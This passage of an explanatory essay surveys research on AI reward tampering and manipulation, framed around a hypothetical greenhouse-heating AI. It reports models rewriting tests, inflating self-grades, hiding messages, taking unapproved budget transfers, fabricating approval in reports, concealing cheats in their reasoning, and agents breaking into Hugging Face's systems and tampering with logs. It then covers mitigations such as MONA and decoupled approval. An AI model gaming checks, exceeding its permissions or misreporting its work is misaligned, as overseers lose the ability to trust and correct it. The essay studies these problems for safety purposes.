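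The AI could also alter the pickers who stay. It might wear down their expectations until a cold break room seemed normal, or put a sedative in their tea. They would still answer the questionnaire honestly. If the grower replaced it with a perfect scanner for contentment, the scans would confirm their answers, and the AI could use the readings to find the right dose.

Sedating the pickers to make them content amounts to wireheading them. A person's contentment ordinarily depends on how things are going for them, much as a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the air. The sedative makes the pickers content without warming their cold break room. Unlike a grower deceived by a false report, they need not be mistaken about anything, since the task was to make them content and they are. The fault lies in how the task was stated, because the grower meant working conditions that the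 pickers would have been content with before they were sedated.

Krueger and colleagues warn that rewarding an AI for leaving people's preferences as they are differs from removing its incentive to change them, and that removing the incentive is often better. An AI rewarded for preserving the pickers' preferences would have a reason to keep them from hearing that a neighbouring farm pays more. An AI with no incentive either way would have no reason to stop good arguments and new evidence from changing their preferences. It could still change people by accident, because removing the incentive does not prohibit it from doing so. Designers can try to make an AI indifferent in this way by giving it an objective that ignores its effects on users.

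Altering pickers to make them easier to please is different from a picker becoming so by taking up meditation, even if the altered pickers really are content. As with the grower who came to prefer 15 °C, what matters is whether the change came about through the person's informed judgement, and a contentment score does not measure that.

### How often models manipulate in tests

Whether current models act on such incentives depends heavily on the test. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran 13,590 scenarios with six language models. They defined manipulation as distorting, withholding or structuring information in ways that undermine an informed decision. In each of six settings, they varied the incentive to succeed, the difficulty of succeeding without manipulation, and the instructions, which ranged from banning manipulation to explicitly permitting it.

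| Setting | What the researchers counted | What changed it most |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstating a private valuation by more than 10% | A penalty for misstatement |
| Shared fund | Holding back tokens from a common pool | The instructions |
| Debate | Moving jurors towards a false conclusion | The jurors' initial beliefs |
| Sales | Misleading or false answers to a buyer | The product's defects |
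| Committee | Rating a favoured candidate above comparable ones | The candidate's weakness |
| Inbox | Hiding messages on one topic from the user | The instructions |

The inbox test is the closest to the greenhouse, because the model decides what the person it works for sees. Llama 3.3 70B was told never to let the topic affect its choices, but it still wrongly hid messages on that topic at a rate 20 percentage points higher than for other messages. The gap was below 6 points for the other five models. Llama's gap rose to 72 points when it was allowed to hide the messages. Claude Opus 4.7's gap was zero in nearly every condition. In the sales test, a ban kept misleading and false answers below 5% for all six models.

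A model that did badly in one setting did not reliably do badly in another. The researchers ranked the models in each of the first five settings and found, on average, almost no correlation between the rankings (0.055). With only six models in each ranking, any single correlation is very uncertain. Still, a low score in the sales test would not give a grower reason to trust a model with the inbox.

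The bargaining test deducted penalties for misstatements directly from the payoff. When the penalty exceeded the possible gain, the five models that reason before they answer almost stopped lying, while Llama lied about as often as before. Telling models in the prompt how they would be evaluated had much less effect in four settings. Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive is not enough to change behaviour. The committee test does not fit this conclusion well, since its incentive was also only stated in the prompt and the models did respond to it.

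There are other reasons to be cautious about these rates. The targets were other models or a scripted buyer, and nobody measured whether the tested models recognised the scenarios as tests. Some of the measures also count selfish or biased behaviour, such as keeping tokens back, that doesn't influence another party's decision. In one bargaining transcript in the paper, an agent states a value of 80 when its true value is 1, and this is counted as a lie. But the other agent had proposed 80 after hearing that the true value was below 10, so it is unclear who, if anyone, was deceived. The paper's technical appendix also lists GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 as the models behind the labels GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so some of the results may belong to older systems.

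Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, measured a related behavior, how often an agent takes a useful but usually forbidden shortcut. Ten models each did seven office-like computer tasks in eight variants, with three runs per variant. In one task, an agent had to fix a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team without the required approval. Agents took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

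Blocking the permitted route had by far the largest effect, raising the number of runs with a shortcut from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Telling the agents that success was critical changed nothing. This fits the greenhouse calculation for a night when the boiler is sure to fail. Agents usually tried the honest method first. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked runs. Reminding them of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an accepted way to report that they were stuck. A grower could likewise give credit for an honest message that the boiler cannot cope with the frost.

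These tasks had no live users, so the 5.1% does not measure how often agents manipulate people. The closest thing to manipulation was in some of the agents' final reports. In one, the agent wrote that the finance department had approved an unauthorised transfer. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not treat such mismatches as proof of deliberate deception, but a manager who believed the report would still be misled.

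### How persuasive models are when asked

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models that were instructed to persuade, so its results show how well models can influence people, not how often they try. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

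Elite debaters, who had researched the topics and competed for cash prizes, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then practised against the AI narrowed this gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

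In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Donations can be measured exactly, so the signal would be perfectly accurate, but it would give an AI little reason to be truthful. In the experiments on opinions, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

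The participants had chosen to take part in online studies and were talking to strangers, so a supplier who has dealt with the same grower for years might be harder to persuade. The effects also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months. This limits how much a single conversation can change someone's views, but it matters less for a supplier, who only has to say yes once, or for the user of a recommender that makes new suggestions every day.

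## Whether trained systems pursue their signal

Most of the arguments about tampering describe an agent that ranks its plans by the reward it expects. Developers train a neural network by rewarding some of its actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that similar actions become more likely. They do not write a ranking of plans into it. A greenhouse AI trained this way has earned a lot of reward, but it might aim for a high score, aim for warm plants, or have no goal that definite.

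### What a reward does in training

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that trained systems will probably not aim mainly for reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A greenhouse AI of this kind would rather get full marks while the greenhouse stayed cold than warm it and get none.

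In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. After each press, the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving an arm towards it. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes, and that if it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. But training has only strengthened its tendency to deal with rubbish, which gives it no reason to want that change. If it cares about getting rubbish into bins, it has a reason to avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and stop collecting rubbish.

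Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce a system that pursues reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. He also points to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who mostly aim for other things.

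Some theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually learn the policy that earns the most reward. Turner objects that no real-world agent can meet their conditions, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If an agent never presses the button that delivers its reward, it never gets the reward that would reinforce pressing it.

In 2023 Turner added that the post concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which adjust a network's behaviour directly from the rewards that followed it. He accepts that AIXI, which chooses actions by predicting their rewards, would wirehead, but doubts that any real training process leads towards AIXI. He also allows that a system may have a weaker interest in reward, because if it already acts on the thought "this will bring reward", each reward strengthens that thought as well.

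### Scoring well without trying to

In his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen doubts that a system could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. He returns to the agent that has to work out what earns points in each new video game. To learn what to do, it must treat some observation, such as the number on the screen, as evidence about its goal, and it can also interfere with that observation. His argument depends only on these two points, whether or not anyone calls the observation "reward".

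Cohen thinks part of the dispute is about words. He would say that a chess program believes its reward comes from winning, while others would say it wants to win. He expects the bias that keeps such a program from testing other hypotheses to handicap an agent that faces new situations, so better training should remove it.

He gives a similar answer about evolution, which is slow and selects only on what happens to real people, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a model of the world can generate imagined situations in which an old proxy for reward stops working, and train the policy on those too. This answers Turner only if developers' training covers such situations, including days when the log is good but the air is cold.

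Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments, as he explains on his website, TurnTrout. He had thought that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before a system knows what reward is. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. It may also have learned the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward, and may act it out once it regards itself as a clever AI. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

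### An unlocked scoring program

Suppose the grower trains the AI for a year with the scoring program locked, then accidentally leaves its file unlocked. On Turner's account, the AI will most likely leave the file alone, because reward has never reinforced anything like editing it. The AI may still cut corners in ways that earned reward in training. On Cohen's account, a sufficiently advanced agent with a long horizon would work out that editing the file would increase its reward, and would do it if it could keep the grower from reversing the edit. A weaker agent would leave the file alone on Cohen's account too.

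An honest record from a present-day model is therefore consistent with both accounts. An edit to the file is more informative, provided that nobody asked the model to make it and training had not already rewarded similar edits.

According to TurnTrout, Turner would concede if someone published a result in which a system trained by ordinary RL, with no instruction to maximise reward, chose to get reward without doing the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, not merely find an unintended solution. A stricter version requires evidence that the behaviour did not come from imitating stories about misaligned AI.

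These terms concern motive, while the division between gaming and tampering concerns what the system changes. Neither determines the other, since one system might edit its scoring program out of habit, and another might exploit a loophole in an intact program purely to raise its score.

### From sycophancy to editing the reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) tested whether small misdeeds can lead to tampering. They gave one of the company's Claude models a series of tasks that began with sycophancy and ended with a chance to modify its own reward function. According to a count on TurnTrout, the model modified the function in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 1 in 4,000.

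Turner treats this as support for his prediction, since the model could access a clearly broken reward function and almost never tampered with it. His reading is fair with respect to reward optimization, because a model that reliably preferred reward would have tampered thousands of times more often. But at a rate of 1 in 4,000, an agent that met such an opportunity 4,000 times a day would still take it about once a day. The result is also more than two years old, and developers have since used RL much more heavily on tasks that a program can score.

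### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting proved that an agent should always tamper when nothing stops or punishes tampering, so a model whose reward is the grade it gives its own work should give full marks whatever it writes.

Africa and Ting tested this on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one condition, the models only did the task, and an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In another, they also graded their own answers, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade they gave themselves was the reward.

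When the grade set the reward, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external scoring, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting also measured *grade inflation*, the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not.

Well over half of the inflation, 0.55, would have been there anyway, so at most the remaining 0.37 comes from the link between grade and reward. Even the 0.55 may not all be overconfidence, because the accuracy of summaries was measured with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores low, so a model that gave it 0.75 would appear to inflate its grade although its opinion was reasonable. The film reviews avoid this problem because each has a right answer.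 Inflation on them was about 0.20 when the grade counted and about zero or below when it did not, which is a smaller but cleaner effect.

Both results were closer to gaming than to tampering, and neither requires the model to want reward. Africa and Ting trained with REINFORCE, which makes high grades more likely because high rewards follow them. A model could learn to write a number near 1 after every answer without representing its reward. Its poor summaries can be explained by the lack of any reward for better ones in that condition. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its grades, perhaps because it could already do single-digit sums.

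### Models that can rewrite their tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied a clear case of tampering. They trained two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models were allowed to overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested doing so.

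Both models went through the same three phases, in each of five repetitions:

- For about ten training steps, they often rewrote the tests, but their new tests contained checks that their own programs failed.
- Until about step 25, they mostly attempted honest solutions and solved few of the problems.
- After that they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with lines that only printed a message. This earned the full reward, and it dominated the rest of training.

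Whether a model went back to tampering depended on how much reward it got from honest work. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them and never went back to tampering, but the weaker Llama model still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step, tampering returned sooner with a lower limit. The same relationship holds in the greenhouse calculation, where the unreliable boiler, like a hard programming problem, reduces the reward from honest work.

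Reinforcement explains this without assuming that the models wanted reward. They rewrote tests from the very first step, perhaps because programmers often write tests along with their code, and training then strengthened the kind of rewriting that earned reward. Turner anticipated something similar in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He grants that an AI that happens to press the reward button early in training will learn to press it again, and advises keeping the button out of reach until the AI understands what pressing it would do.

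Wu and Tang also examined the models' internal activity. They used pairs of sentences that differed in a single idea to find the directions in that activity that corresponded to taking a shortcut, deception and awareness of being evaluated. Activity along the shortcut direction correlated most strongly with tampering. It separated tampering from other attempts with a score of 97, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation 100, while unrelated directions such as formality scored between 51 and 57. This suggests opportunism more than a plan to deceive, at least in models this small, although a correlation cannot show what caused the tampering.

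### Agents with tools

Experiments that deliberately give systems write access show what training can produce, but not how often agents in everyday use take such opportunities. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from four companies office-like computing tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every task had an honest solution, and the prompt did not mention evaluation or cheating. Thaman also made harder variants that required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts.

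| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard tasks | Runs with an exploit, harder variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and their initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers and R1-Zero from RL, and R1-Zero's rate was more than twenty times as high. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed the same tendency. The small percentages are less reliable, since each model had fewer than 300 scored runs and 0.6% represents only one or two of them.

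All 13 models cheated at higher rates on the harder variants, where a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. For models that started with rates near zero, no individual increase was statistically significant, but the pattern across models was. A developer who tested only on the standard tasks would have found no cheating by the two Claude models.

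Most of these exploits were gaming. The most common kind, at 31%, was faking or skipping a required step, and another 24% used answers that the agent found near the task. In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the checking program, which required only three numbers and a file, and submitted made-up numbers and an empty file. Thaman counts tampering separately. An agent could tamper, for example, by changing how many times a speed test repeated so that its program appeared faster. Tampering was one of the two main kinds of exploit for o3, o1, o4-mini and R1-Zero.

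The newest model in that study dates from late 2025. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested eight newer models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, on 20 tasks from large open-source projects. The agents could read files but not change them, they had no internet access, and Gui had removed every trace of the official solution, so they could neither find the answer nor tamper.

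Nearly all the models looked for the answer anyway. They searched the project's history for later versions, then the hidden storage behind that history, and then the rest of the machine. The searches usually began after an honest attempt had stalled and clustered on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested as a baseline, searched this way on only one task, where looking through installed software was part of the job.

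These were attempts at gaming, though fairly mild ones by some standards. Gui recorded whether each kind of search occurred at least once in three runs, not how often, and describes no rule against looking for an existing fix. A human engineer who suspected that a project had already fixed a bug would probably look too. But the engineer would not usually be taking a test, as the models were, and at least one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reasoned that its task resembled a benchmark and that the official fix might therefore still be somewhere in the files.

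### Eleven hours or 270

Cheating can also ruin measurements of a model's abilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same tools.

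The estimate depended on how those runs were counted. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Tabbit (2026) lists a third result of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the figures reliable. The model's behaviour was the same in every case, so the more than twentyfold difference came from people's decisions about what to count as success.

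The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. Using a bug or a hidden solution is gaming as long as the scoring stays intact. Covering its tracks would be tampering if the model altered records METR used to judge the run. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, since undetected cheating counts as an honest success. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post.

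### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes a hack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

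About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox, used the board. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the evaluation. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results, sometimes by attempting to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and the investigators concluded that the motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

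The cheat was gaming if it exploited a flaw in the evaluation, and the attempts on the logs were tampering. The break-in was neither by itself, but if the investigators are right about the motive, it was a means to both. A greenhouse AI might similarly break into the thermometer manufacturer's files to learn how the sensor can fail.

Of the cases here, this one looks most like the planning that the formal arguments describe, because the agents treated the scorer as an object in the world, studied it and worked out how to influence it. But noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so any motive inferred from them may rest on false records. The agents' task was also to succeed at an evaluation, so they may have studied the scorer in order to pass, without valuing the score for its own sake.

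### A wish, a habit or a misreading

Three explanations could account for most of these cases. A system may have learned to want a high score. It may have learned a habit, such as searching for leaked answers, because doing so used to raise its score. Or it may have misread its instructions and thought the shortcut was allowed. These explanations predict different behavior when the instructions or the scoring change.

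| What changes | If it wants the score | If it has a habit | If it misread the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone clearly forbids the shortcut | It stops where it expects to be caught | It takes the shortcut less often, or as before | It stops |
| The shortcut no longer raises the score, and the system knows this | It stops | It goes on for a while | It may go on, since it thinks the shortcut is allowed |
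| The score comes from a new kind of measurement | It looks for a new way to raise it | It tries the old shortcut or does the task | It depends on the new instructions |

The best evidence on the effect of forbidding cheating comes from Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They used RL to train four open models to write programs, with prompts that described three ways to cheat the tests. A model could tamper by ending the test run early with a false sign of success or by adding a file that rewrote failures as passes, or it could game the tests by exploiting a weakness in how they compared answers. The five versions of the prompt ranged from asking for cheating to prohibiting it.

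All four models learned to cheat. More and more of their programs passed the ordinary tests, while almost none passed a stricter check. Prohibiting cheating delayed it and made it rarer but did not prevent it. When prompted not to cheat, the models often left the cheat out of their written reasoning or presented it as legitimate. When the researchers questioned one model, it could still identify the three methods as cheating, but it described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

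A model that can identify the cheat has not simply misunderstood what counts as cheating. But the experiment is weaker evidence about other models than it seems, because training kept rewarding the forbidden cheats whenever they worked. It shows that reward can overcome an instruction and leaves open how a finished model responds to a ban it was never rewarded for breaking.

Instructions often have a large effect on finished models. In office tasks set by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, reminding two Gemini models of the policy prevented most of the shortcuts they had taken. Gui cites audits of coding agents in which naming the forbidden sources reduced the agents' searches for answers, while cutting off the internet did not stop the searches. Misreading, or a tendency to assume that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed, is a good explanation for shortcuts that disappear after a clear rule,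 though a system that wanted the score would also become more careful if the rule suggested that someone was checking. Shortcuts that remain after a clear rule need another explanation.

Agents' explanations of their shortcuts are limited evidence of why they take them. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of the exploits by models whose reasoning was visible, and the agents typically described the exploit as an efficient or practical step. Those descriptions fit misreading, but a habit might produce them too. Even an explicit mention of reward is ambiguous, as TurnTrout points out. "To get higher reward" may be a loose way of saying "to do well", a phrase learned from text about AI, a step towards some other goal, or a real desire for reward.

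Cheating can also spread without further training. Hu and colleagues took ten programs that one of the cheating models had written for other tasks and showed them to models that had no part in the training. All ten had passed the ordinary tests, and most used the file that rewrites test results. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9% of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. The researchers suggest that the file looked like reusable testing equipment. These models received no reward during the experiment, so the examples must have prompted the change. A tendency to pursue the score could still have made some models more likely to copy the examples.

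A habit can also spread beyond the task where it was learned. Thaman recounts a 2025 study at Anthropic in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also behaved deceptively and attempted something like sabotage in some other tests. If cheating can lead to sabotage, a grower who finds that the AI is acting from habit has only limited reason to be relieved.

Gui favours habit as the explanation for the searches, a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answers did leak. This is plausible, since the models went on searching where there was nothing to find. But they did not know this, so an agent that wanted a high score might have searched in the same way. Gui also did not examine how developers had trained the models. The Hugging Face agents' behaviour is harder to explain as a fixed habit, because they kept inventing new methods for days. None of these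 results meets Turner's conditions, because nobody gave the systems a clear and repeated choice between the reward and the task.

Suppose the greenhouse AI has been warming the thermometer. The grower could offer it such a choice by telling it truthfully that from Monday its score will come from a sealed sensor it cannot reach. An AI that wanted the score would leave the old thermometer alone and turn up the boiler, or look for a way into the sealed sensor. An AI acting from habit might keep warming the old thermometer for a while, even though this no longer raised its score. To learn whether the AI cared about the plants, the grower would then have to offer it full marks for a cold greenhouse and none for a warm one. Both tests depend on the AI believing the grower, and an AI that has been through many evaluations may suspect that it is being tested again.

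## Restricting a general system to its task

A grower who cannot tell what an AI is aiming for can still limit what it gains by tampering. Current-RF optimization protects the scoring program, belief-based rewards protect the readings, and uninfluenceable learning protects the judge's feedback. Other restrictions protect several parts of this measurement channel at once, because they change how the AI plans or what its training reinforces. They also tend to reduce the AI's usefulness more, since much of a general AI's value lies in planning ahead, working with people and finding methods that nobody had thought of.

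### An agent in a sealed room

Tampering often takes time. The AI has to order a lamp, get someone to hang it and then collect the reward over the following days. An AI that aims only for reward in the next hour has no reason to start such a plan.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent based on this idea. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It maximises only the reward for the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator leaves, it has received every reward it was trying to maximise.

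In the greenhouse version, the grower walks into the room, asks for a week's heating plan, scores it and leaves. The AI gains nothing by having someone warm the thermometer or lie to the fuel supplier, because nothing that happens outside the room can change a score it already has.

But the grower is still in the room, and the AI is rewarded for a plan that convinces the grower, whether or not the plan is correct. Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people can recover from such a failure. If a plan turns out to be faulty, a better-informed team can go back and ask for the best argument against the next one. They also consider an agent that threatens the operator with harm outside the room. They answer that the agent could act there only through the operator, who can avoid the harm by doing nothing after leaving. Doing nothing works less well for a grower who has to heat a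 greenhouse all week and may not know which of the AI's instructions is harmful.

The agent plans with whichever model of the world it finds most probable, and this might be one in which its reward depends on events outside the room. The design therefore penalises models that use more memory, and the proof also assumes that any accurate model of this kind needs more memory than a correct one. As tentative support, the researchers found that memory use rose with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard. Even if this assumption holds, the guarantee applies only in the limit of long experience, and no real computer could run the algorithm.

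The restriction has major drawbacks. The AI cannot order fuel or repair a vent, and the grower has to score the heating plan before anyone has tried it.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply a short horizon to agents that do act in the world. Ordinary RL credits an action with the rewards that come after it:

r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

MONA, short for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*, credits the action only with

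r_t + approval_t

The second term is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn to take preparatory steps, but only if the overseer can see why they are useful.

Suppose the greenhouse AI orders a small heater on Monday and puts it beside the thermometer on Tuesday. Ordinary training rewards Monday's order for Tuesday's high reading. Under MONA, the reward for the order depends only on how the grower judges it on Monday. If the grower sees no use for the heater, the order gets no reward, even if the grower doesn't suspect tampering.

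Farquhar and colleagues use the directed-path test to show that the agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, perhaps by claiming that the heater is for germinating seeds.

Researchers compared MONA with ordinary RL in three settings. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary RL, Gemini answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitting a program that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA submitted a program that sorted the list. The MONA model received less measured reward than the one trained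 with ordinary RL but did better on separate tests.

In the next setting, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With ordinary RL, the model scored higher than this, even though a monitor detected almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to hint at nationality through tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect the score.

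The remaining setting was a small board where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. The designers wanted only one box pushed in, so a camera ended the game when it detected the first. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. Training with MONA also corrected an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time.

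The approval must not depend on results. When the researchers based approval on whether a fixed copy of the model reached the right loan decision from the summary, the hints about nationality came back. Similarly, a grower who waits for Tuesday's log before approving Monday's order restores the incentive to tamper.

MONA does not prevent a trick that fits into a single step. The programming model could still write a program that just lists the expected answers, and one misleading e-mail could win the grower's approval. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

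A short horizon also removes a deterrent. The AI that heated honestly for the first 85 days of the season did so to protect its later rewards. An AI that counts only today's reward lacks that reason, so if it can warm the thermometer within the day, it will do so from the first day whenever the chance of detection is below 14%.

MONA's main drawback is that the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. For this reason, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised developers to improve monitoring first. The agents in the Hugging Face incident have since spent days working on their scorer. MONA is meant to discourage long plans of this kind, but it would have helped only if training had encouraged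 them.

### Asking about a different action

Even a short-sighted agent can take an action that corrupts the supervisor's verdict on that action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents *decoupled approval*, which breaks the link between taking an action and influencing its verdict. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and the verdict changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

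Suppose the greenhouse AI is equally likely to choose heating or tampering. The grower's honest verdict is 1 for heating and 0 for tampering, and tampering adds 5 to the next verdict.

| Action | Average verdict if the AI asks about what it did | Average verdict if it asks about an independent action |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 1 | 3.5 |
| Tampering | 5 | 2.5 |

In the last column, the extra 5 arrives half the time whichever action the AI asks about. This adds 2.5 to both averages, so heating still leads by 1. Similarly, a threat that makes the grower approve of everything spoils the grower's feedback, but it does not make training reinforce the threat more than any other action.

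The proof assumes that tampering shifts all verdicts equally, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. If the AI persuades the grower that lamps beside thermometers are good practice, only the verdict on lamps rises. Suppose the AI does this with probability p, and the verdict rises by 5 each time. Asking about the lamp then earns 5p on average, so training favours heating only if p is below 20%. The researchers likewise suspect the method may still work if such actions are rare.

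They tested it in a three-dimensional game where an agent collected apples. The game stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent could push. The table shows the results for one of their two learning methods and for two comparison agents.

| Source of feedback | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
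| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independent action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from short-sighted approval. An agent trained on approval of its own actions tampered when the blocks lay on its way to the apples but did not go looking for the blocks. Asking for approval of an independent action instead reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. With the other learning method, the same change reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

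The approval in these tests came from a program trained on the true reward. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody had carried out, which is harder than judging what has just happened.

### Giving no credit for some effects

A designer can also let the AI plan far ahead but choose which effects of its actions count. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for it and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The agent then earns credit for the effects of an action a, except those that pass through the delicate part, Z:

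U(a, Z_ā)

Here ā is a default action, and Z_ā is what the delicate part would have been if the agent had taken the default.

In the greenhouse, Z could be what the grower wants, and the default could be to send the log without comment. Suppose the grower would approve a greenhouse at 15 °C with a probability of 10%, but the AI's articles about low-energy vegetables raise this to 90%. Heating earns approval 85% of the time, so an ordinary agent sends the articles instead. The path-specific objective scores the articles by what the grower would have wanted without them. Their score is then only 10%, so the AI heats the greenhouse.

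The designer could also treat the scoring program or the objects next to the thermometer as delicate, so one objective can block several routes. But someone has to identify each route in advance.

Since the AI could still change the grower's wants by accident, Farquhar and colleagues assume that the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut when handled clumsily. They offer no general way to prove that something is stable.

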